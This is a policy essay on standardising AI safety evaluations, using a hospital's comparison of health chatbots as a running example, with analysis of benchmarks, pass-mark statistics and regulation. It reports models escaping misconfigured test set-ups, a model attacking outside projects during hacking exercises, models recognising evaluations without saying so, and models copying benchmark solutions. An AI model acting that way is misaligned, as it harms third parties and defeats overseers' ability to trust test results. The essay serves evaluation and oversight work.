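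Developers could agree on terms and reporting, so that "attack success rate" means the same thing in every safety report and each report gives the number of attempts. They could agree on procedure, such as how testers isolate a model and how much time outside evaluators get. They could use the same test items, such as the 300 fasting prompts. Or they could agree on a pass mark, such as a rule that developers may not release a chatbot to patients if it gives a dangerous dose in more than 1% of its answers to those prompts. Developers can share a reporting format without agreeing on anything else, but a pass mark means little until they have agreed on most of the rest.

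Ulurmak and Kurban compared the public evidence on ten leading models and found no broad safety protocol that developers had applied consistently to all ten. Developers used different threat models, numbers of attempts, graders and reporting conventions.

### Terms and reporting

At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog at Princeton. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based on a literature review and conversations with 16 experts, describes two ways a developer can game an evaluation. The developer can train the model on the test data or pick the tests on which the model does well.

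Developers can easily report only the tests that favour their chatbot, even if they measure every result honestly. Suppose two chatbots are equally safe, and chance decides which does better on each of 20 tests. Each will probably win about ten, and each developer can publish only its wins. A rule that makes developers list their tests before running them and publish every result can prevent this, but it can't stop them from training on the test data.

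Developers should also report how uncertain their results are and log later corrections. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It recorded the change in a public log, so anyone who had copied the old scores could find out. If another developer corrected its scores without a log, readers might keep using the old ones to compare the two models.

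Most of what a reader needs is safe to publish. A developer can state who tested the model, for how long, with how many attempts and with what grader error rate, without revealing any working attacks. Companies object that full disclosure would expose proprietary data and help attackers, and CSET accepts these as understandable reasons for keeping details private. CSET would like a respected body such as NIST, the American standards agency, to collect and publish good testing practices, or at least to keep bringing people together to agree on them.

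Shared terms can also make weak evidence look official. CSET notes that people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards, although the results only show what happened under particular conditions at one time. Requiring developers to report what the testers left out would help more than agreeing on a definition of red-teaming, which wouldn't correct that impression.

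Another gap is in how outsiders report the weaknesses they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that conventional security testing has rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that with AI models he just wrote a paper and put it online. If a hundred companies have built a flawed model into their products, telling only the model's developer may leave them all exposed. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, proposed a disclosure system adapted from software security. Agreeing on where to send such reports seems easier than agreeing on how to measure safety, and it would help users sooner.

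### Procedure

In 2026, models under evaluation reached the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face, because the set-ups meant to contain them were misconfigured or insecure. Such incidents harm people who have no part in the test, so there is a case for common containment rules even if no one ever compares the results.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened the controls on its training and evaluations. For Astra, it added stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring of every run in which the model used tools. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop a run, and OpenAI paused work that didn't yet meet the new rules. A common minimum standard would extend such controls to developers and outside evaluators that haven't had an incident to learn from.

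Britain's AISI has tested one precaution that takes little effort, telling the model clearly what is out of bounds. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other models simulated everything Astra could reach, so nobody was at risk. When the instructions did not specify whether Astra could use the internet, it took malicious actions, such as attacking outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500.

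A clearer instruction therefore prevented most of the attacks, but at a rate of two in 500, a developer that ran 10,000 such exercises could still expect about 40. The rule has to require both a clear scope and a barrier that works when the model ignores that scope. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be fake, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

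Common rules could also strengthen the bargaining position of outside evaluators, who currently take whatever access they are offered. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio got four days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and had to reduce the scope of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms". He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A fixed minimum would delay some releases and be excessive for a minor update, so the minimum should probably depend on how much the model has changed.

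Critics of early standards reply that nobody yet knows the right methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well, and that the results get less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, treats protocols that organisations can share as a goal for future research. It also warns that evaluations of a model's values can give very different results after simple design changes.

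The immaturity of evaluation science is a good reason not to make everyone use the same attack method, but it is a poor reason to avoid containment rules, since a tester can disconnect a network cable without a mature science. Rules on minimum access and declaring conflicts of interest don't depend on one either. Rules about how to measure safety need more caution. CSET suggests that a red team testing a model's safeguards should always attack a version without them too, so that readers can see what the safeguards add. It also suggests counting how many characters or words an attacker must change to get past a newer version. The comparison is close to ordinary experimental practice, but the count needs more work because a one-word change may take an expert a week to find.

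Large companies may also write the rules to suit themselves. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Accenture, which will place evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship that involves promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, doubts that people with the necessary expertise can have avoided all contact with the companies.

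A standards committee needs people with industry ties for their expertise, but if industry staff fill it, they might choose rules that place no burden on their employers. Public declarations of interest and seats for academics, users and small developers would reduce this risk but not remove it. But leaving procedure to private negotiation gives large companies even more influence, because they then set the terms with each evaluator separately.

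### Shared test items

A difference between two chatbots' scores is easier to interpret if both answer the same prompts under the same conditions. The most thorough checks of widely shared test items come from coding, which matters for safety because OpenAI tracks it under its policy for severe risks. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a real problem from an open-source project, and hidden tests check the fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. It published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of leading models.

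OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some hidden tests required a function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description did not include.

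That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. If these problems can't be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so real progress could raise it by only about three points.

OpenAI also checked whether the answers had leaked. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. This amounts to automated red-teaming of a benchmark. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did so for one problem from its identification number alone.

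OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the Center for AI Safety would also track it, using the same set-up for every model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported a second audit and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken, while panels of five engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had separately audited the full set and judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. He had raised the problem with the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

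The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could honestly have passed more than about 70%, but some broken tasks accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Standardising the set-up gives every model the same conditions, but it can't fix broken tasks.

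The two audits are good evidence against writing a named benchmark into a rule. OpenAI's recommendation lasted less than a year, and a regulator would have taken longer to change course. But outsiders could find the faults because the items were public. The health chatbot's private fasting test might contain just as many bad items without anyone outside the company knowing. The second audit also shows that people are still useful for checking tests. Agents did much of the work, but the engineers more often noticed tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

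Newly written items don't solve the problem for long. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores had become too close together to tell the models apart well. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, but so were 42.9% of those less than two years old.

Somebody therefore has to maintain a shared test, but often nobody does. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who make safety benchmarks. The interviewees had hoped that developers would use the benchmarks to compare models and that outsiders could use them to hold developers to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used them. Only one had regularly updated his benchmark. He gives each dataset an expiry date because he expects public prompts to end up in training data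 almost at once. Another had meant to improve his but lost the incentive when he heard nothing about its use.

Interviewees who worked in industry said they did not rely on published benchmarks to evaluate their own systems. They used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could keep adapting. One interviewee saw safety benchmarks partly as public relations, and another worried that they give developers a false sense of safety. Five people, found mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent a whole field, but the industry interviewees' choice is still telling because they build such tests themselves.

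Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks and internal evaluations should complement each other, with signals from real use showing when to revise or retire a benchmark. They suggest that a body such as NIST could collect these signals. Combining public and internal tests partly answers the objection that products differ too much to share test questions. For example, a coding assistant and a health chatbot could share questions about suicide, while only the health chatbot takes the fasting test. But experts may not agree on the right answers even to shared questions. One interviewee, who works on mental health, described long training sessions and several rounds of labelling because clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

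Shared items would spare people some disturbing work. If six developers each have people write and check 1,000 prompts about suicide, those people handle 6,000 prompts in all, compared with 1,000 for a common set. People would still have to check the grader's accuracy on each model separately, because each model gives different answers. A set that six companies use may also leak sooner, so people would have to write replacements more often.

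Developers that all use one standard test would share its blind spots. Suppose any one test has a 30% chance of missing a particular harm. If six developers wrote their tests independently, the chance that all six would miss it is 0.3⁶, or less than one in 1,000. With a single shared test, it is 30%. The real advantage of separate tests is smaller, because many test writers work in English and assume Western institutions, so their tests would overlap a good deal. The advantage also disappears unless the developer that finds the harm tells the others. The sensible compromise is a small common set of tests alongside each developer's own, with a duty to report new kinds of failure to the others.

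Some items can't be public in any case, since a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators keep some evaluations and datasets confidential, which would also make them harder to game, but notes that a government would need in-house expertise to build its own. Secrecy has a drawback, as the SWE-bench audits show, because outsiders can't find faults in items they can't see. A second organisation should therefore check the secret set, and whoever runs the evaluation should make sure the developer doesn't keep the prompts that reach its servers. Once an item is retired, the organisation holding it can publish it unless it is dangerous.

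### When the model recognises the test

A model can recognise a test item it has never seen before as a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Newer figures are higher, but they come from different tests, so they can't be used to show a trend. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests can therefore miss most cases of evaluation awareness.

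In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, showed them to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Their main measure is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation record a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

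Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. OpenAI found something similar when it replayed past coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer over all tasks. Awareness that the models didn't express could still have affected both figures.

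When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signals of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested), some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a situation is contrived, which it would also do with real users. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model breaks a rule because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

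For now, testers can't assume that models behave the same when they know they are being tested, nor that every good result is faked. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, believes that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models think nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, is less pessimistic. He sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue their own long-term goals. But he also says it is very hard to learn much from results about settings other than the ones tested.

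Models can probably recognise a famous fixed set of prompts more easily than a fresh one, so evaluation awareness weakens the case for developers sharing common test items. OpenAI's replayed tasks came from real work inside the company. When a model had to pick the real record from each pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A hospital's developer could not give patients' conversations to a rival for this kind of test, but it could run the same procedure on them itself.

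*EvalDetectBench* makes a similar case for sharing methods instead of wording. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed that this understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08 on their scale. A standard that fixed those five questions would have treated models unequally, even though every model got the same questions. Standardising the procedure for choosing the questions would have been fairer.

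### Pass marks

A pass mark gives outsiders something simple to demand, and it may force a decision that everyone could avoid if they only had a long report. People interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that evaluations don't always change what companies do or whether they release a model. The institute wants regulators to be able to block models or applications that appear unsafe, and regulators would need some idea of what counts as unsafe to do that.

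The arithmetic of a pass mark is less simple. Suppose a chatbot passes the fasting test if it gives no more than three dangerous answers to 300 prompts, a limit of 1%. The chance of passing depends on its true rate of dangerous answers, p:

P(pass) = sum over k = 0 to 3 of C(300, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 300. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 1% passes only about 65% of the time. One with a rate of 2%, twice the limit, passes about 15% of the time. If the developer may test that second chatbot five times with fresh prompts, it has about a 55% chance of passing at least once, although it is no safer. A pass mark therefore needs a rule about repeated attempts, and developers have to report every failed attempt.

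Developers will also train their models to score well on the standard tests. One benchmark maker said that anything you measure often enough becomes a bad measure. Another doubted that a good or bad score on a safety benchmark means anything clear, beyond letting a company declare its product fine. If the hospital only asks for a pass, the developer has little reason to pay the diabetes nurse to look for new problems.

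In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked three uses of current evaluations from most to least workable: exploring risks, investigating a particular model or company, and compulsory testing before release. The defective benchmarks and the rise in evaluation awareness since then give little reason to change the order. *The Singapore Consensus* is more hopeful about risk thresholds, the levels of measured risk at which a developer has to act. Song and colleagues think that even competitors may want to cooperate on these, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information, because an incident at one company can hurt all of them.

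A threshold that triggers further work is safer than one that ends it. When OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the company's highest level of hacking ability, it strengthened the controls before it was certain. If that judgement had been wrong, the company would have lost some time and money. If a dangerous chatbot passes by mistake, it reaches patients with a certificate. Pass marks for release make more sense where the product is narrow and experts agree on what counts as failure, such as advising a patient to take insulin for a meal they will skip. Even then, a pass should be only one of the conditions for release.

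### How far to go at each level

The hospital's problem is mostly with reporting and procedure. It could learn a good deal from two reports that list every test, every attempt and everything left out, even if the tests differ. A common set of test items would help further, but only if somebody has the money and authority to replace the items.

| What developers would share | What to require now | Argument that survives | Objection that survives |
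|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and reporting | A full list of tests and results, with attempts, grader errors, omissions and later corrections | Readers can see when a developer has picked its tests, and nobody has to wait for better methods | A complete report can still describe a poor test |
| Procedure | Containment, a clear scope, minimum time and access, and declared conflicts of interest | Unsafe set-ups harm outsiders, and evaluators can't bargain for access alone | Methods of attack and measurement are too immature to fix, and large firms may shape the rules |
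| Test items | A small common set that a funded body audits and replaces, alongside each developer's own tests | Scores become easier to compare, and fewer people have to write severe prompts | Items leak, contain faults, share blind spots and may be recognisable as tests |
| Pass marks | Thresholds that trigger more testing or stronger safeguards, and limits on release only for narrow, well-understood harms | Outsiders get a clear demand, and a bad result has consequences | Chance and repeated attempts can produce a pass, and passing may replace looking |

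## Applying the standards and rules that exist

The hospital could ask both developers which standards their testing follows. A developer could give a long, truthful answer without having improved its tests, because most of these standards are voluntary, several are still drafts, and the binding rules apply mainly to the companies that train the largest models.

Suppose the health chatbot's developer wants to do better than that with one finished evaluation, the fasting test. The test has 300 prompts from 30 situations, plus 60 similar but harmless prompts. A model graded the answers, and its grading was checked against the diabetes nurse's. The test found no failures.

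### Finding a standard that fits

The closest document to an international standard is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, which links government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed it in July 2026 for a meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the Network's first guidance of this kind.

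Read strictly, the Network's guidance doesn't cover the fasting test. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret the results, red-teaming (including automated tests of refusals), and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The fasting test is home-made, began as a red-team finding and measures behaviour. The Network may cover some of these areas later, but for now the tests most likely to involve severe material get the least guidance. Much of the advice is still useful, and an evaluator hired by the hospital to rerun the test would be closer to the intended reader.

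The Network built on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a voluntary draft called AI 800-2. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST published it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. Researchers at Princeton University objected that accuracy alone is not enough and asked NIST to give reliability more weight. Reliability matters to patients, for example, because a chatbot with good average accuracy may still give the right insulin advice one day and the wrong advice the next.

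Another NIST draft suits a home-made test better. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method, which helps organisations design evaluations around their own goals instead of using generic tests. The comment period closed on 6 October.

The other risk is that a user tries to trick the chatbot into giving the herbal diet plan. For this, the developer can use AISI's published principles for testing safeguards against misuse and its template for applying them. NIST (2026) is also drafting common terms for attacks on AI systems, with comments open until 18 December. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC include a project on red-teaming in their 42119 series on testing AI. NIST has proposed an overarching framework for AI testing that would fit alongside such standards.

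### Taking the fasting test through the guidance

**Purpose.** The Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before testing, and to say what they leave out. "Medical safety" is too vague, but "whether the chatbot, in the patients' app, gives an insulin dose for a meal that the patient will skip" is precise enough for someone else to check. In AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute also asks what decision the result will inform and which results would change that decision. The test isn't worth paying for if the developer will release the chatbot in Indonesia whatever the result.

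The Network also regards preregistration as best practice. The developer would write down and approve its plan, including a draft of the results report, before testing starts. The developer has already run the fasting test, so it can't preregister this result, but it can preregister for the next version.

**Justification.** The developer has to explain why these prompts represent the danger patients face, and compare the test with existing ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Network cites, requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The fasting test is internally valid if the chatbot passed because its answers were safe and not, for example, because the grader never read the doses in a table. It is externally valid if the result also holds for real patients using the app, and reproducible if another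 team that follows the record gets much the same result.

External validity is the hardest of these to show. Singapore's institute argues for testing the whole system people use, under realistic conditions and with realistic data, not only the underlying model. The developer has done some of this by using the app with web search on. But a model wrote most of the prompts, and nobody has compared them with what patients type during Ramadan.

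The Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the safeguards, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers) and the settings that control randomness. Evaluators should keep full logs of the chatbot's answers and the grader's verdicts. Even at the least random setting, answers can vary because of how the provider processes requests.

The Network's advice on splitting test items could make a small test much less informative. If evaluators adjust the prompts or settings to get better performance, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. The fasting test would then have 60 to 90 prompts for its final result. If there are 60 and all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%, compared with 1% for the full set, assuming the prompts are independent.

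The independent part matters even more here. Variations on one situation can't go into both sets, or the final set will contain near copies of what the developer tuned on. The developer would have to split the 30 situations, which leaves six to nine for the final result. If the variations on each situation pass or fail together, six situations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The Network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items in each set matters more. It is better not to tune at all. Patients use the app as it comes, so the developer can test it with its normal settings and keep all 300 prompts for the final result. If the developer has already retrained the chatbot on some of them, new situations are needed.

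**Attempts.** Evaluators should run each item several times and combine the results in a way that fits the purpose, such as an average for typical use or the worst case for risk. The developer already has one attempt at each of the 300 prompts and 50 at each of the 30 original wordings, so it only has to report the two results separately and explain why each matters.

**Comparison with people.** The Network recommends a human or AI baseline where it suits the purpose, and says the baseline should be statistically sound. Here, the obvious baseline is the nurses who answer the hospital's telephone line. If one nurse answers all 30 questions without a dangerous mistake, her true error rate could still be as high as 10%, and her results may not represent the other nurses. The developer would need many more answers from many more nurses to show that the chatbot is safer than the telephone line.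 If it only wants to know whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice, it can leave out the baseline and explain why.

A more demanding comparison is between people who have the model's help and people who don't. Evaluators call the difference uplift, and it matters most for risks such as chemical weapons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on evaluating uplift on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is a misleading name. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, an executive order in late September told American agencies to use "SI" in place of "AI", but for now defined it as the same technologies. Documents about SI may therefore apply to developers of ordinary chatbots.

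**Grading.** The Network wants evaluators to decide separately whether to automate grading, because automation can lead them to measure whatever a machine can score easily. It then wants them to check the automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

A representative sample isn't enough to test the grader on rare harms. The chatbot passed every fasting prompt, so even if the grader agreed with the nurse on 200 of the chatbot's answers, nobody would learn whether the grader would catch a dangerous dose. The sample also needs known failures from older versions of the chatbot.

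**Uncertainty.** The Network asks for standard errors or intervals with every result. The usual standard error for a failure rate p over n prompts is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate p and its standard error are both zero. A developer could therefore follow the advice and report a failure rate of "0% ± 0%", even though the true rate could be 1% or higher. The developer should report the upper bound instead.

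The bound also depends on how similar the prompts are. NIST recommends a statistical model that can take this into account, and demonstrated it on 22 language models and three benchmarks in a report called AI 800-3. Applied to the fasting test, a simple version would be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + uᵢ

Here p is the chance of failure on a prompt from situation i, μ is the general level of difficulty and uᵢ is how much harder or easier that situation is than the rest. If the uᵢ vary widely, the ten variations on a situation mostly pass or fail together. A rough shortcut gives the number of independent prompts that the test is worth:

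effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variations per situation, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. If a test has 300 prompts, with ten variations on each of 30 situations, and ρ is 0.5, it is worth about 55 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. But nobody can estimate ρ from a test without failures. The developer would have to estimate it from older versions that did fail, or report the cautious bound of 10%.

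Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as they can about their aims and methods, but withhold dangerous datasets and working jailbreaks. Almost nothing in the fasting test is dangerous to publish, so the developer could give the hospital everything except a set of fresh prompts kept for the next version.

It should also have a place to send problems that outsiders find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes calls for safe harbours, which are promises that a company won't sue or ban people who test its product in good faith. A nurse at the hospital who tries to get a dangerous answer may be breaking the chatbot's terms of use, so she has a reason not to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a way to send reports to every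 company affected. A useful report of the fasting failure would include the exact version, the whole conversation, how often the failure recurs, who could be hurt and which other products use the same model.

### What an AILuminate grade would add

The developer could also put the chatbot through a benchmark that somebody else runs. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is probably the best known for general safety. Its first full version, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime and suicide to unqualified advice on health, law and money. Developers can practise on half of its about 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. Several models trained to recognise unsafe answers grade the chatbot's responses together.

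Each chatbot gets one of five grades. It is graded Excellent if at most 0.1% of its answers break the rules. The other grades depend on a reference system. MLCommons built this system from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
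| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

A hospital manager can understand these grades at once, but they are coarse. If the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, "Good" covers rates from 1% to 3%, so one "Good" chatbot may break the rules three times as often as another. "Very good" covers rates from just above 0.1% to 1%.

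Awarding the top grade requires extremely accurate graders. On 12,000 hidden prompts, a limit of 0.1% allows 12 unsafe answers. If the graders wrongly flag one safe answer in a thousand, a perfectly safe chatbot would reach that limit through false alarms alone. If they tend to miss unsafe answers, a chatbot can get the top grade without meeting the limit.

A good grade is also weak evidence that a chatbot handles fasting safely. A chatbot could give the dangerous dose every time and still be graded Excellent, because few of the 12,000 prompts, if any, would concern insulin and missed meals. The first version used single messages, so it couldn't catch a failure that first appears on the sixth message. MLCommons has since added a separate benchmark for jailbreaks. The hospital could reasonably use AILuminate to check a chatbot for glaring general faults, but it would still need the fasting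 test.

Governments are also building tests with hidden items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that scores models on data they can't have seen, though it begins with models that interpret images. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts curated the questions, PhD-level reviewers checked them, and Scale AI, the data company behind Outlier, ran about 30 models on them. The models often recognised that a question was risky and answered it anyway, which a test that only had them label risky questions would have missed. They also didn't refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

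### Who can make a developer comply

The strongest rules are in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones, to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. They can show that they have done so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

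The developer of the health chatbot probably falls outside these duties unless it trained one of the largest models. If it built the chatbot on another company's model, that company has to evaluate the model but won't test this app, with these instructions, on patients who fast. Other laws, such as medical device rules, may apply to the app.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap because it covers only developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Before releasing a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence,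 while public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

This approach can produce evidence without writing immature methods into law. But California hasn't yet settled how detailed the frameworks must be or how officials should sort through incident reports, and the report says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. If nobody in government can rerun a test, the state will mostly have to take companies' results on trust. Staff also move between the companies and the organisations that study or regulate them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California emergency office, which receives the incident reports.

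The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the companies promise to set up internal controls, give a team the power to carry them out, hire an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes the flexibility and points out that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. But the companies choose their own auditors, who need no licence. The auditors check whether a company has adopted its controls, not whether its tests are any good, so a company could pass with a fasting test that misses half the dangerous answers.

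Some researchers want audits graded by depth, so that readers can tell them apart. The lightest would be a time-limited examination of one system, and the most demanding would be continuous checks that could detect a developer's attempts to deceive the auditor. The word "audited" would be more useful to the hospital if it knew which grade of audit it was getting.

American federal testing is harder to assess from outside. The centre at NIST that drafted the benchmark guidance is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information, citing a White House official, that three senior CAISSI staff will move to the White House. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government asks companies to submit their most powerful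 models 30 days before release but won't publish how it assesses their hacking risk. Semafor's writer thinks critics make too much of the secrecy, since the methods hardly exist yet. That may be true, but the hospital and rival developers can't learn anything from a secret assessment.

Britain relies on companies' goodwill for access to their AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share them. That became a practical problem in September 2026, when press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. In October the minister for AI said AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

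*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 12 October 2026) sets out a plan to work with industry on practices that could later become formal standards. The institute says it isn't trying to mandate requirements. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticises the government's wider plans for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The AI Security Institute can still influence developers who want its help, but others can decline it.

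The hospital may be the most effective regulator of a small developer, because it can refuse to buy the chatbot until it sees the full record of the fasting test, and it can write that condition into the contract.

### What the documents leave out about people

| Issuer and document | Binding? | Covers benchmarks? | Covers red-teaming? | Welfare of testers and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, best practice for automated evaluation | No | Yes | No, excludes it | Nothing |
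| NIST, draft AI 800-2 | No | Yes | No | Not among its topics |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is; the Code is voluntary | Yes | Yes | Nothing in the evaluation rules |
| MLCommons, AILuminate | No | Yes | Jailbreaks, in a separate benchmark | No effect on the grade |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for frontier developers | The developer chooses its methods | The developer chooses its methods | Protects some employees who report dangers |
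| White House accord | No, though the FTC might act on broken promises | Not specifically | Not specifically | Not among its four commitments |

California's whistleblower protection comes closest to an entry in the last column. It protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a danger to the public. It does not help a rater employed by a contractor in Nairobi who can't sleep after a week of rating conversations about suicide.

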